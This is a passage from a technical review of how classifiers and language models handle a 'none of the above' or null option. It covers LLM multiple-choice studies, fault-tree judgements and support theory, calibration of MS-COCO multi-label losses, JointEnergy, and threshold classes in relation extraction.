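If the model underestimated the odds of "none of the above" by the same factor on every question, the base-rate correction for a background class would work here too. Raising the option's probability from 10% to 25% triples its odds, so the correction would add $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ to its logit. Temperature scaling is less suitable because it never changes the order of the options, so "none of the above" would still come second wherever it came second before. Kadavath and colleagues did find, however, that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained as an assistant. Neither correction helps a model that can't distinguish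 the questions where "none of the above" is right from those where it is wrong.

### Questions that the models could already answer

A model might fail to choose "none of the above" because it never knew the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, ruled this out by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options. They then replaced the right answer with "none of the above". On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini 44%. The other five models chose it 17% to 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Showing the models solved examples with "none of the above" as the answer raised GPT-4o's rate to 69% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 17% to 7%.

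*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on three versions of each question: the original, one with "none of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Original | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
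| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

When the option replaced a wrong answer (last column), the average fell by six points, so the models also chose it when it was wrong. If they simply avoided it, the questions would have become easier, because only three real choices would have remained.

Tam and colleagues also recorded the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to its chosen option. When "none of the above" was right, that probability fell by only 0.03 on average, while accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because they seem to have measured accuracy with step-by-step reasoning and the probabilities without it, but a gap this large suggests severe overconfidence.

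Some of the drop comes from bad questions. For example, when "a fetus" is removed from the options in an MMLU question about the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed its basic structure, "an embryo" is a defensible answer. Kadavath and colleagues thought the replacement sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions, but when Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter them, only about half in the social sciences and 73% in science and mathematics passed. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with people's on 72% of a sample, so some ambiguous questions probably remained.

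In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a clinician check every altered question, and 68 remained after the check. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The four other models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on ambiguous questions, though 68 is a small sample.

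Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. In an experiment by David DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, average exam scores fell from 61% to 42%. The models' average fell further, from 74% to 35%, but on different questions.

Training can change how often a model chooses "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions of all three kinds, rewarding right answers over wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. If the option is right for half of the questions, the training raises overall accuracy from 46% to 56%. If it is right for a quarter, as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy is about 55% with or without the training. Most of the effect resembles adding a constant to the option's logit, and the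 best constant depends on how often the option is right.

### Models of 2026

Models of 2026 still have this weakness, but the strongest ones make far fewer of these errors. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. On questions a model had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%. GPT-5 mini did so on 12.8% of the mathematics questions, but on 42.2% of a smaller set from many subjects.

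Kim and Jung gave four points for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer and gave none for abstaining. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, when the right answer may not be listed, a model should choose an option only if its probability of being right is above 0.2. A penalty of half a point lowers that threshold to 0.11, and a penalty of two points raises it to 0.33, but GPT-5 mini's error rate stayed at about 13% under all three penalties. Either its wrong choices had probabilities above these thresholds, or it made little use of the scoring rule. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the penalty, and 9.1% when it also explained that there might be no valid option.

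Kim and Jung's questions never listed a right answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error, using reading-comprehension questions with "none of these" as a printed option and the right answer removed from 40% of them. The models answered without extended reasoning. The first two columns of figures give error rates in per cent. The last, calculated from them, gives the share of all questions on which the model chose "none of these".

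| | Chose a listed option when none was right | Chose "none" when a listed option was right | Total use of "none" (ideal: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3 | 18.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0 | 27.0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2 | 16.4 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7 | 13.9 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3 | 8.7 | 23 |

Gemma 3 shows the same pattern as in 2022, but the two strongest models chose "none" too often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "none" almost exactly as often as it was correct, but only because its errors cancelled out. It picked a listed option on about a quarter of the questions with no right answer listed, and chose "none" about as many times when a listed option was right. All eight open-weight models, including the two Gemma models in the table, picked a listed option on 34% to 56% of the questions with no right answer listed.

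Neither study measured the probability of the "none" option, so neither can show whether its calibration has also improved. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured probabilities in somewhat older models that answer questions about videos. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, the models gave that option much less probability than the wrong options combined. They were nearly as confident in their choices as on the original questions.

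### Why models miss the option

In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues proposed that a model picks the least wrong option without rejecting the others. To test this, they took the questions that each model answered reliably and turned every option into a yes/no question. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. If its errors on three wrong answers were independent, it would reject all three for 39% of questions. It chose "none of the above" for 60%, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. They are still common enough to account for its failures.

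These results look worse than the good true/false calibration that Kadavath and colleagues reported. This may be because GPT-4o had further training as an assistant, and that kind of training distorted calibration in their models.

More direct support comes from changing the wrong options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tests Jev and two similar models on lists of passages where "none of the above" is the only right answer. All three models chose it every time when the passages were random, but only 79% to 88% of the time when they were plausible distractors. The option was worded the same way in both tests, so an aversion to that wording can't explain the difference.

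Another explanation is that "none of the above" refers to the other options and has no content that connects it to the question. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses this property in a test where "none of the other answers" is the right option. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9% in this test, while the reasoning model o3-mini's fell from 89% to 65%. A model can't recognise the right option by association here, but it can still find it by checking each option. In line with this, telling the video model Qwen3-VL to check every option step by step raised its use of "none of the above" from 17% to 48%.

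Removing the self-referring option doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues replaced right answers with meaningless symbols and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so for about 60% of the questions, much as before. Eltahir and colleagues also deleted "none of these" from the list and permitted it only in the instructions, and all eleven models then chose wrong answers more often. Models evidently do better with such an option in the list than without it.

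Sánchez Salido and colleagues also suggest that models learn to avoid "none of the above" because exams often include it but seldom make it the right answer. This would explain scores such as GPT-3.5's 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, although very tempting wrong answers could also produce such scores. The 20 solved examples in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment are some evidence against learned avoidance, since they showed the model that the option was often right.

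Tests of wording are also evidence against the idea that models have learned to distrust the phrase "none of the above". If they had, they should do better with a less familiar phrase. But Tam and colleagues found that three models chose "none of the above" 37% of the time when it was right, and "answer not found" only 24% of the time when that was right. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered 32% of mathematics problems correctly when the right option was always "none of the above", and 17% when it was always "something else". None of these studies tested the idea directly by counting how often "none of the above" is correct in the training data.

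The least-wrong explanation has the best support so far. There could also be a smaller learned bias against "none of the above", which would explain why training on altered questions so easily changes how often that option is chosen.

### The same error in people

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found a similar error in people. In *Fault Trees*, they showed people a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car might fail to start into branches. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems", and estimated the share of failures in each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the combined share of the missing branches.

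| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and vandalism removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | none |
| Starting system | 0.195 | none | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | none |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | none | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | none |
| Vandalism | 0.051 | none | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| What "all other" should be | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.611 |

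People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Car mechanics made the same error, but a smaller one. People also considered a branch more important when it was split into two.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains both effects. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description $A$ has a degree of support $s(A)$, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

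$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

This is a softmax in which the support is the exponentiated logit. Under the theory, a general description has at most as much support as its parts have in total when they are named separately. "All other problems" can therefore get less support than a list of those problems would.

The first shortened tree shows how large the loss can be. If the full-tree estimates are used as the supports, battery, fuel and engine together have 0.533. For "all other problems" to receive 0.140, its support must be 0.087, since 0.087/(0.087 + 0.533) = 0.140. Its support in the full tree was 0.078, so the three removed branches added only 0.009 when people had to think of them unaided, compared with 0.390 when they were named.

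Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, give three possible reasons for the error. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes a branch covers, or may trust the tree to be complete. Each has a possible counterpart in language models. For example, a model that can pick the right answer from a list may not produce it when the list omits it. This would fit Tam and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell more than three times as much in business ethics as in college mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer without the options.

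## MS-COCO image tagging, where an image may have no tag

Most networks that tag photographs have no "none of the above" option. MS-COCO, the most widely used dataset for this task, has 123,287 photographs and labels for 80 types of object, such as "person", "fork" and "zebra". According to *PVLR* (2024), an image has about 2.9 labels on average, so the average base rate of a label is 2.9/80, or 3.6%. A typical network computes 80 logits in one pass and applies a sigmoid to each, so it can indicate that an image has none of these objects only by giving all 80 labels low probabilities.

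Only 1,069 MS-COCO images (0.9%) have no label, and some studies leave these out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 122,218 images in *Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration*, exactly 1,069 fewer than the full dataset. Their benchmark therefore seems to exclude every image for which "no tag" is the right answer.

### Strictly proper losses

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the images that look a certain way show a fork. If the network gives "fork" a probability of $p$ on these images, its average loss is

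$$\eta\,L_+(p) + (1-\eta)\,L_-(p),$$

where $L_+$ is the loss on an image that has the label and $L_-$ the loss on one that doesn't. The loss is strictly proper if, for every $\eta$, this average is smallest at $p = \eta$ and nowhere else. Binary cross-entropy, with $L_+ = -\log p$ and $L_- = -\log(1-p)$, is strictly proper, so an ideally trained network would output the true frequencies.

However, a typical image has about 3 positive labels and 77 negative ones, most of them easy. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, argued that the negatives dominate training, so the network learns too little from the positives. The focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, shrinks the loss on easy cases of both kinds:

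$$L_+ = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad L_- = -p^{\gamma}\log(1-p).$$

Ben-Baruch and colleagues gave positives and negatives separate exponents, and ignored negatives whose probability is below a margin $m$:

$$L_+ = -(1-p)^{\gamma_+}\log p, \qquad L_- = -p_m^{\gamma_-}\log(1-p_m), \qquad p_m = \max(p-m,\,0).$$

*Asymmetric Polynomial Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2023) reports that the usual settings of the asymmetric loss for MS-COCO are $\gamma_+ = 0$, $\gamma_- = 4$ and $m = 0.05$. Mean average precision, which measures how well each label's scores rank the images, was 84.0% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with the focal loss and 86.6% with the asymmetric loss.

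Neither of the new losses is strictly proper. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved this of the focal loss for every $\gamma$ above 0. With a yes/no label, its ideal output is always closer to 0.5 than the true probability is, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The asymmetric loss with the usual settings pushes outputs upwards instead. Minimising the average loss gives these ideal outputs:

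| True probability | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Asymmetric loss, usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The asymmetric loss distorts a network's outputs, but they still rise with the true probability, so mean average precision isn't affected. Decisions are affected, because the output reaches 0.5 when the true probability is only 0.13, and a threshold of 0.5 therefore assigns any tag with a true probability above 0.13.

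The distortion is largest for improbable labels, which are the ones that matter for an image without tags. For the focal loss, Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a formula that reverses it:

$$\eta = \frac{h(p)}{h(p) + h(1-p)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\log v}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, it turns an output of 0.19 back into 0.02.

Ben-Baruch and colleagues also found that, at the end of training with cross-entropy, the network's average confidence (the probability it gave the correct answer) was 0.23 lower on positives than on negatives. They took this as a sign of poor training, and their loss removed the gap. But a calibrated classifier must have such a gap if its labels are rare and it makes any errors. Its average output has to equal the base rate, so the total shortfall on positives has to equal the total excess on negatives. Since there are about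 27 negatives for each positive, the average shortfall on a positive is 27 times the average excess on a negative. If confidence were 0.8 on both, the average output would be 0.22, six times the base rate of 0.036.

### Losses that are both asymmetric and proper

*Towards calibrated multi-label deep neural networks* (Cheng and Vasconcelos, 2024) attributes the poor calibration of networks trained with asymmetric losses to the fact that these losses are not strictly proper. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Cheng and Vasconcelos's remedy as a strictly proper asymmetric loss combined with a regulariser on pairs of labels. The remedy significantly reduced calibration error on several multi-label datasets without lowering accuracy.

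A loss can be both asymmetric and proper because properness fixes only the ratio of the two slopes. For the average loss to be flat at $p = \eta$, the slopes have to satisfy

$$\frac{-L_+'(p)}{L_-'(p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Cross-entropy satisfies this condition, and so does any loss that multiplies both of cross-entropy's slopes by the same positive function of $p$. A designer can therefore give low probabilities less weight in training, but only by the same factor for images with the label and images without it. The asymmetric loss doesn't satisfy the condition because it reduces the slope only for images without the label.

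Cheng and Vasconcelos measured calibration by pooling the predictions for all labels. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) argue that pooling can hide errors in single labels, so they bin each label separately. They also split predictions at 0.5 and weight all bins equally, which keeps the many easy negatives from dominating the result.

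### How networks trained with these losses are calibrated

*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports results on photographs of eyes with several possible diseases. The ECE was 27.5% for a network trained with the asymmetric loss and 5.5% for one trained with cross-entropy. Platt scaling, which replaces $\sigma(s)$ with $\sigma(s/T + b)$ and fits $T$ and $b$ on held-out data, reduced these to 2.9% and 2.8%. Most of the asymmetric network's miscalibration was therefore a smooth distortion that two parameters could correct. Temperature scaling, which fits only $T$, can't correct an upward shift like this one because it never moves an output across 0.5.

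Platt scaling needs labelled data from the place where the classifier will run. Schwinger and colleagues tested four classifiers that identify birds in sound recordings, where several species can sing at once. Two were mostly overconfident and two underconfident, and the errors differed between sites. Ten minutes of labelled recordings from a site were enough for Platt scaling to improve calibration significantly, while using one correction for all sites worked less well.

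The focal loss sometimes improves calibration even though it isn't proper. Henning and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tag news articles with topics from a set of 103. By their measure, the calibration error was 7.8% with cross-entropy and 5.4% with the focal loss. Giving positives more weight when their label was rarer raised the error to 14.8%, and to 20.4% on the rarest topics.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute such gains to two errors that cancel. Large networks tend to be overconfident, and the focal loss pulls their outputs towards 0.5. In line with this, the best $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10 rose with network depth, from 0 with 8 layers to 1 with 20 and 2 with 110. On 30 other datasets, cross-entropy was usually better. The formula that reverses the focal distortion also made calibration worse for the standard 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, because it removed the pull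 towards 0.5 and left the overconfidence.

Results on MS-COCO are similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of tagging network with ten methods each. Compared with their baseline loss, the focal loss raised ECE by 15% on one network, left it almost unchanged on another and lowered it by 18% on the third. (Only relative changes are safe to use, because some of the maximum errors they report exceed 100 and so can't be percentages.) Label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, lowered ECE by 49% to 58%. Their own method lowered it by 59% to 72%. It raises the target most for absent objects that resemble a present one, such as "potted plant" when the image shows a vase. Mean average precision hardly changed.

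### From 80 probabilities to the probability of no tag

If the labels are independent given the image, the probability that none applies is the product

$$P_0 = \prod_{k=1}^{80}\,(1 - p_k).$$

If every $p_k$ is 0.02, the probability $P_0$ that no label applies is $0.98^{80}$, or about 0.20. These probabilities therefore imply about an 80% chance that at least one label applies, even though each label on its own has a 98% chance of being absent.

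The product magnifies small errors. If the true probability of each label is 0.01 and the network outputs 0.02, the ECE is only 0.01, but $P_0$ is 0.20 when it should be 0.45. The losses in the table above cause much larger errors. If each label has a true probability of 0.02, the ideal output under the focal loss is 0.19, which makes $P_0$ about 0.00000005. Under the asymmetric loss, lowering an output below 0.05 never reduces the loss. If a network outputs at least 0.05 for every label, $P_0$ is at most $0.95^{80}$, or about 0.017, which implies at least a 98% chance that even a photograph of an empty sky contains some object.

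Even if each label is perfectly calibrated, multiplying the probabilities that each label is absent can make the probability of no tag too low or too high. Suppose a blurred surface has a 0.1 probability of being a dining table set for a meal and is otherwise an empty desk. "Dining table", "fork", "knife" and "spoon" then each have a probability of 0.1, and either all four apply or none do. The probability that none applies is 0.9, but the product is 0.66. Now suppose a distant animal is equally likely to be any of MS-COCO's ten kinds of animal. Each label has a probability of 0.1, so the product is 0.35, but the correct probability is 0 because one of the ten labels must apply.

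Only the correlation between labels that remains after the network has processed the image matters. Forks and knives often appear together, but for a sharp photograph of a fork by itself, the network can give both labels probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the product is then accurate. The product is least reliable when the probabilities are far from 0 and 1. In the extreme case, a network that ignores the image and always outputs the base rates is calibrated for each label. Its product is at most 0.052, reached if all the base rates are equal, while the real share of untagged images is 0.009.

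The separate probabilities can't fix this. If each of the 80 labels has probability 0.02, the coherence bounds from the first section allow a benign probability anywhere from 0 to 0.98. The probabilities determine the expected number of labels, which is their sum, 1.6, however the labels are correlated. But an average of 1.6 labels can mean one or two on every image, or all 80 on one image in fifty and none on the rest.

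One way to avoid assuming independence is to treat each possible set of labels as a single class. "Fork and knife" would be one class, "fork" alone another, and the empty set a third. These sets exclude one another, so a softmax can share probability among them, and the empty set becomes an ordinary benign class. With 80 labels, however, there are $2^{80}$ sets, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, and the images in MS-COCO cover fewer than one in a billion billion of them. Henning and colleagues also point out that a predicted set counts as wrong if a single label is wrong. In practice most systems compute a set's probability by multiplying per-label probabilities, which again assumes independence. A simpler solution is to train one extra sigmoid for "no listed object", as some safety monitors do.

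### JointEnergy

Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed a score called JointEnergy for recognising images that show none of the listed objects. It needs no extra training and has nothing to tune. For logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ it is

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{s_k}\right),$$

and the detector rejects an image if $E$ is below a threshold $\tau$.

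JointEnergy is the product from above in another form. The sigmoid gives $1 - p_k = 1/(1+e^{s_k})$, so $\log(1+e^{s_k}) = -\log(1-p_k)$. Adding this up over the labels gives

$$E = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k) = -\log P_0.$$

Because $P_0 = e^{-E}$, rejecting an image when $E < \tau$ is the same as rejecting it when $P_0 > e^{-\tau}$. If each of the 80 labels has probability 0.02, $E$ is 1.62 and $P_0$ is 0.20.

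Wang and colleagues interpret the score differently, as combining how common such images are with how likely the image would be if all the labels applied at once. That condition is odd for MS-COCO, where it would require 80 kinds of object in one photograph. The product gives a simpler explanation, because the event to detect is that no label applies. $E$ equals $-\log P_0$ exactly for any logits, and independence matters only for whether $P_0$ is the right probability. According to *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024), Zhang and Taneva-Popova (2023) later concluded in *A Theoretical Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Classification* that JointEnergy is the optimal probabilistic score for this problem.

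Wang and colleagues tested it on networks for MS-COCO and two other tagging datasets, PASCAL-VOC with 20 labels and NUS-WIDE with 81. The outliers came from ImageNet categories outside each label list, such as dolphins, croissants and bamboo for MS-COCO. For each score, the table shows the percentage of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images.

| Score | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
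|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 79.9 | 74.1 | 88.5 |
| Highest logit | 43.5 | 45.1 | 56.5 |
| Sum of logits | 95.5 | 87.2 | 96.5 |
| Sum of probabilities | 45.0 | 38.6 | 50.8 |
| JointEnergy | 33.5 | 41.0 | 49.0 |

The sum of logits fails because the absent labels dominate it. For an image of a kitchen, it matters little whether "zebra" has a logit of −8 or −12, but the difference changes the sum by 4. In JointEnergy, either logit contributes less than 0.001. The sum of probabilities, which estimates the expected number of labels, handles absent labels equally well but counts each near-certain label as about 1. JointEnergy counts a label with a logit of 5 as about 5, so one unmistakable object is enough for a high score. JointEnergy had the highest AUROC on all three datasets (92.7% on MS-COCO, compared with 89.3% for the sum of probabilities), although the sum of probabilities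 accepted slightly fewer outliers on PASCAL-VOC.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but one of their illustrations suggests that $P_0$ was far from calibrated. A photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person had a JointEnergy of 3.23, and an outlier that the network classified as a bird had 2.19. JointEnergy ranked the two correctly, unlike the highest logit. As probabilities, these scores correspond to a 4% chance that the photograph shows no listed object and only an 11% chance that the outlier shows none.

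The experiment also concerns unfamiliar images rather than familiar ones without a tag. Wang and colleagues define an outlier as an image with no listed label, but they dropped the untagged images from NUS-WIDE, and those in MS-COCO appear to count as familiar. Calibrating $P_0$ requires untagged images. MS-COCO's standard validation set has 367 of them among 40,504 images, which should be enough to fit a Platt curve from $E$ to the observed share of untagged images. The result would be calibrated to the annotations, but Ben-Baruch and colleagues note that annotators often miss objects, and a single missed object can make an image that should have a tag look untagged.

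### The quasibinary classifier

Liao, Gavves and colleagues (2021), in *Quasibinary Classifier for Images with Zero and Multiple Labels*, designed an output layer between a softmax and separate sigmoids. The denominator of a softmax differs from image to image, but the quasibinary classifier divides by a constant $C$ that is the same for every image and every label:

$$q_k = \min\left(\frac{e^{s_k}}{C},\; 1\right).$$

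As with sigmoids, the probabilities for an image need not sum to one. During training, $C$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits in a batch of images, divided by the number of true labels in the batch. The probabilities in the batch therefore sum to the number of true labels. The loss is $-\log q_k$ for each true label, plus a penalty if any $q_k$ exceeds 1. After training, $C$ is fixed at a running average of its past values. About 0.1% of the test probabilities were above 1, and Liao and colleagues set these to 1.

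This amounts to one large softmax over every image-label pair in the batch, scaled up by the number of true labels. An untagged image has no correct target in an ordinary softmax, but here its logits still contribute to $C$, so training pushes them down. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives $q_k = \eta_k$ for each pair, so the ideal outputs are the true frequencies, as with cross-entropy. The labels affect each other only during training; once $C$ is fixed, each probability depends only on its own logit.

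To test on images without labels, Liao and colleagues took CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, and removed the labels from two classes in each group. They trained on images from all 100 classes, using those from the 40 unlabelled classes as examples of "none". The softmax in the table uses a uniform target for unlabelled images, as outlier exposure does.

| Classifier | Accuracy on labelled images (%) | Average top probability on unlabelled images (%) | AUROC for telling them apart |
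|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sigmoids | 77.8 | 14.7 | 0.901 |
| Softmax with flat target | 80.7 | 59.8 | 0.800 |
| Quasibinary | 80.6 | 6.9 | 0.913 |

The quasibinary classifier was as accurate as the softmax and gave the lowest probabilities to unlabelled images, which should ideally get zero. It was only slightly better than sigmoids at detecting these images. The unlabelled test images came from the same 40 classes as in training, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect images from unfamiliar classes.

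On MS-COCO, Liao and colleagues measured the ECE of the four most probable labels for each image. It was 2.8% for the quasibinary classifier, 26.8% for sigmoids and 32.2% for a softmax. The softmax's four probabilities sum to at most one, so their average can't exceed 0.25. If about half of the chosen labels were right, as the F1 score of 54.7% suggests, the softmax was underconfident on average, although Liao and colleagues describe it as overconfident.

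The figure for sigmoids is harder to explain, because cross-entropy is strictly proper and the eye network trained with it had an ECE of 5.5%. Liao and colleagues blame the independent training of the labels. Overfitting is another possible cause, and they didn't try Platt scaling, which might have removed much of the gap. We also can't learn much about untagged images from the four most probable labels, because $P_0$ depends on all 80. The quasibinary classifier has no output for the empty set either, so estimating the probability of no tag from its outputs still requires the product, which assumes the labels are independent.

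## Emotion labels measured against "none" in Llama 3

The networks that tag MS-COCO images compare each label's probability with a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Other classifiers replace the threshold with a null label, an extra label scored separately for each input, and assign only the labels that score higher, if any. Networks trained to use a null label work well, and with one training loss, the differences between the other labels' scores and the null label's score give correct probabilities. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) compared emotion labels with a null label in Meta's Llama 3 language models. Their null label was the word "none", which the models had never learned to use as a cut-off, and the resulting probabilities were far too high.

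### A cut-off inside a ranking

A program that ranks topics by their relevance to a document doesn't show where the relevant topics end. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2008) solved this in *Multilabel classification via calibrated label ranking* by adding an artificial label that should rank below every relevant topic and above every irrelevant one. They call it a calibration label because it gives the ranking a zero point. The method outputs no probabilities, so "calibrated" doesn't have its usual meaning here.

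The method trains one classifier for each pair of labels to predict which of the two should rank higher. Each label gets a vote for every comparison it wins. Fürnkranz and colleagues proved that the classifier comparing a topic with the null label is equivalent to a yes/no classifier for that topic. The classifiers for the other pairs can correct its mistakes. Suppose there are ten topics, and the yes/no classifier for "sport" wrongly rejects a story about sport. If "sport" wins against the nine other topics, it gets nine votes. If the yes/no classifiers accept two other topics, the null label gets only eight votes, so "sport" ranks above it and is still assigned to the story.

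They tested this on Reuters-RCV1, a collection of 804,414 news stories with 103 possible topics, using simple linear classifiers. With the null label, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.9%, compared with 79.9% for separate yes/no classifiers. Precision rose from 80.2% to 86.8%, while recall hardly changed. With the same ranking, assigning the top three topics to every story gave an F1 score of 79.7%, and using each story's true number of topics gave 88.0%. The null label achieved a little more than a third of that improvement over always assigning three topics.

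### Threshold classes in relation extraction

Relation extraction finds statements about pairs of people, places and other entities in a text. For example, a Wikipedia article on the politician John Stanistreet links him to the city of Bendigo by two relations, "place of birth" and "place of death". Most pairs in an article have none of the listed relations. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling*, suspected that a network's probabilities don't mean the same thing for every pair, so no single threshold suits them all. Their system, ATLOP, learns a threshold class with its own logit $s_0$. If $P$ is the set of relations that hold for a pair and $N$ the set of those that don't, the loss is

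$$L = -\sum_{k \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \in P} e^{s_j}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \in N} e^{s_j}}.$$

The first term pushes the true relations above the threshold class, and the second pushes the others below it. On DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with 96 kinds of relation, the learned threshold gave an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 60.6% for the best fixed threshold. Tuning a separate threshold for each relation worked best on the development data but gave 60.4% on the test data. *DREEAM* (2023), a later system built on ATLOP, kept the threshold class.

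ATLOP's loss produces a cut-off, but the differences between logits don't give correct probabilities. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely relations always holds, so each has a true probability of 0.1. Minimising the loss makes $\sigma(s_k - s_0)$ equal to 0.25 for each, because the relations share softmaxes.

Zhou and Lee (2022), in *None Class Ranking Loss for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, compare each label with the null label separately:

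$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[\, y_k \log \sigma(s_k - s_0) + (1-y_k) \log \sigma(s_0 - s_k) \,\bigr],$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if label $k$ applies and 0 if it doesn't. This is binary cross-entropy with $s_k - s_0$ in place of the usual logit. Zhou and Lee proved that the optimum is

$$s_k - s_0 = \log \frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of label $k$. The sigmoid of the difference is then exactly $\eta_k$, or 0.1 for each of the ten relations.

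An ideal network could reach the same probabilities without a null label, but the extra logit lets the network raise or lower all the probabilities together, which may be easier to learn. The null logit doesn't estimate the probability that no label applies, since adding 5 to every logit, including $s_0$, leaves the loss unchanged. The proof covers only the plain loss. For relation extraction, Zhou and Lee added a term that compares the null label with the average of the other logits, and ignored negatives that were already far below the null label. Both changes move the optimum away from the true probabilities.

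With the same network, DocRED F1 was 64.1% for the extended loss, 63.4% for ATLOP's loss and 63.5% for ordinary cross-entropy with a tuned threshold. But a null label needs training examples where no other label applies. Zhou and Lee showed this with 55,840 computer science abstracts, all of which had at least one subject. Using the null label as the cut-off gave an F1 of 71.9%, compared with 73.1% for the same network with a tuned threshold and 73.8% for one trained with cross-entropy. The loss also has to train the null label as a cut-off. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues used the null label with a network trained by cross-entropy, F1 on the DocRED development data fell from 61.1% to 41.7%.

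### Emotions that annotators disagree about

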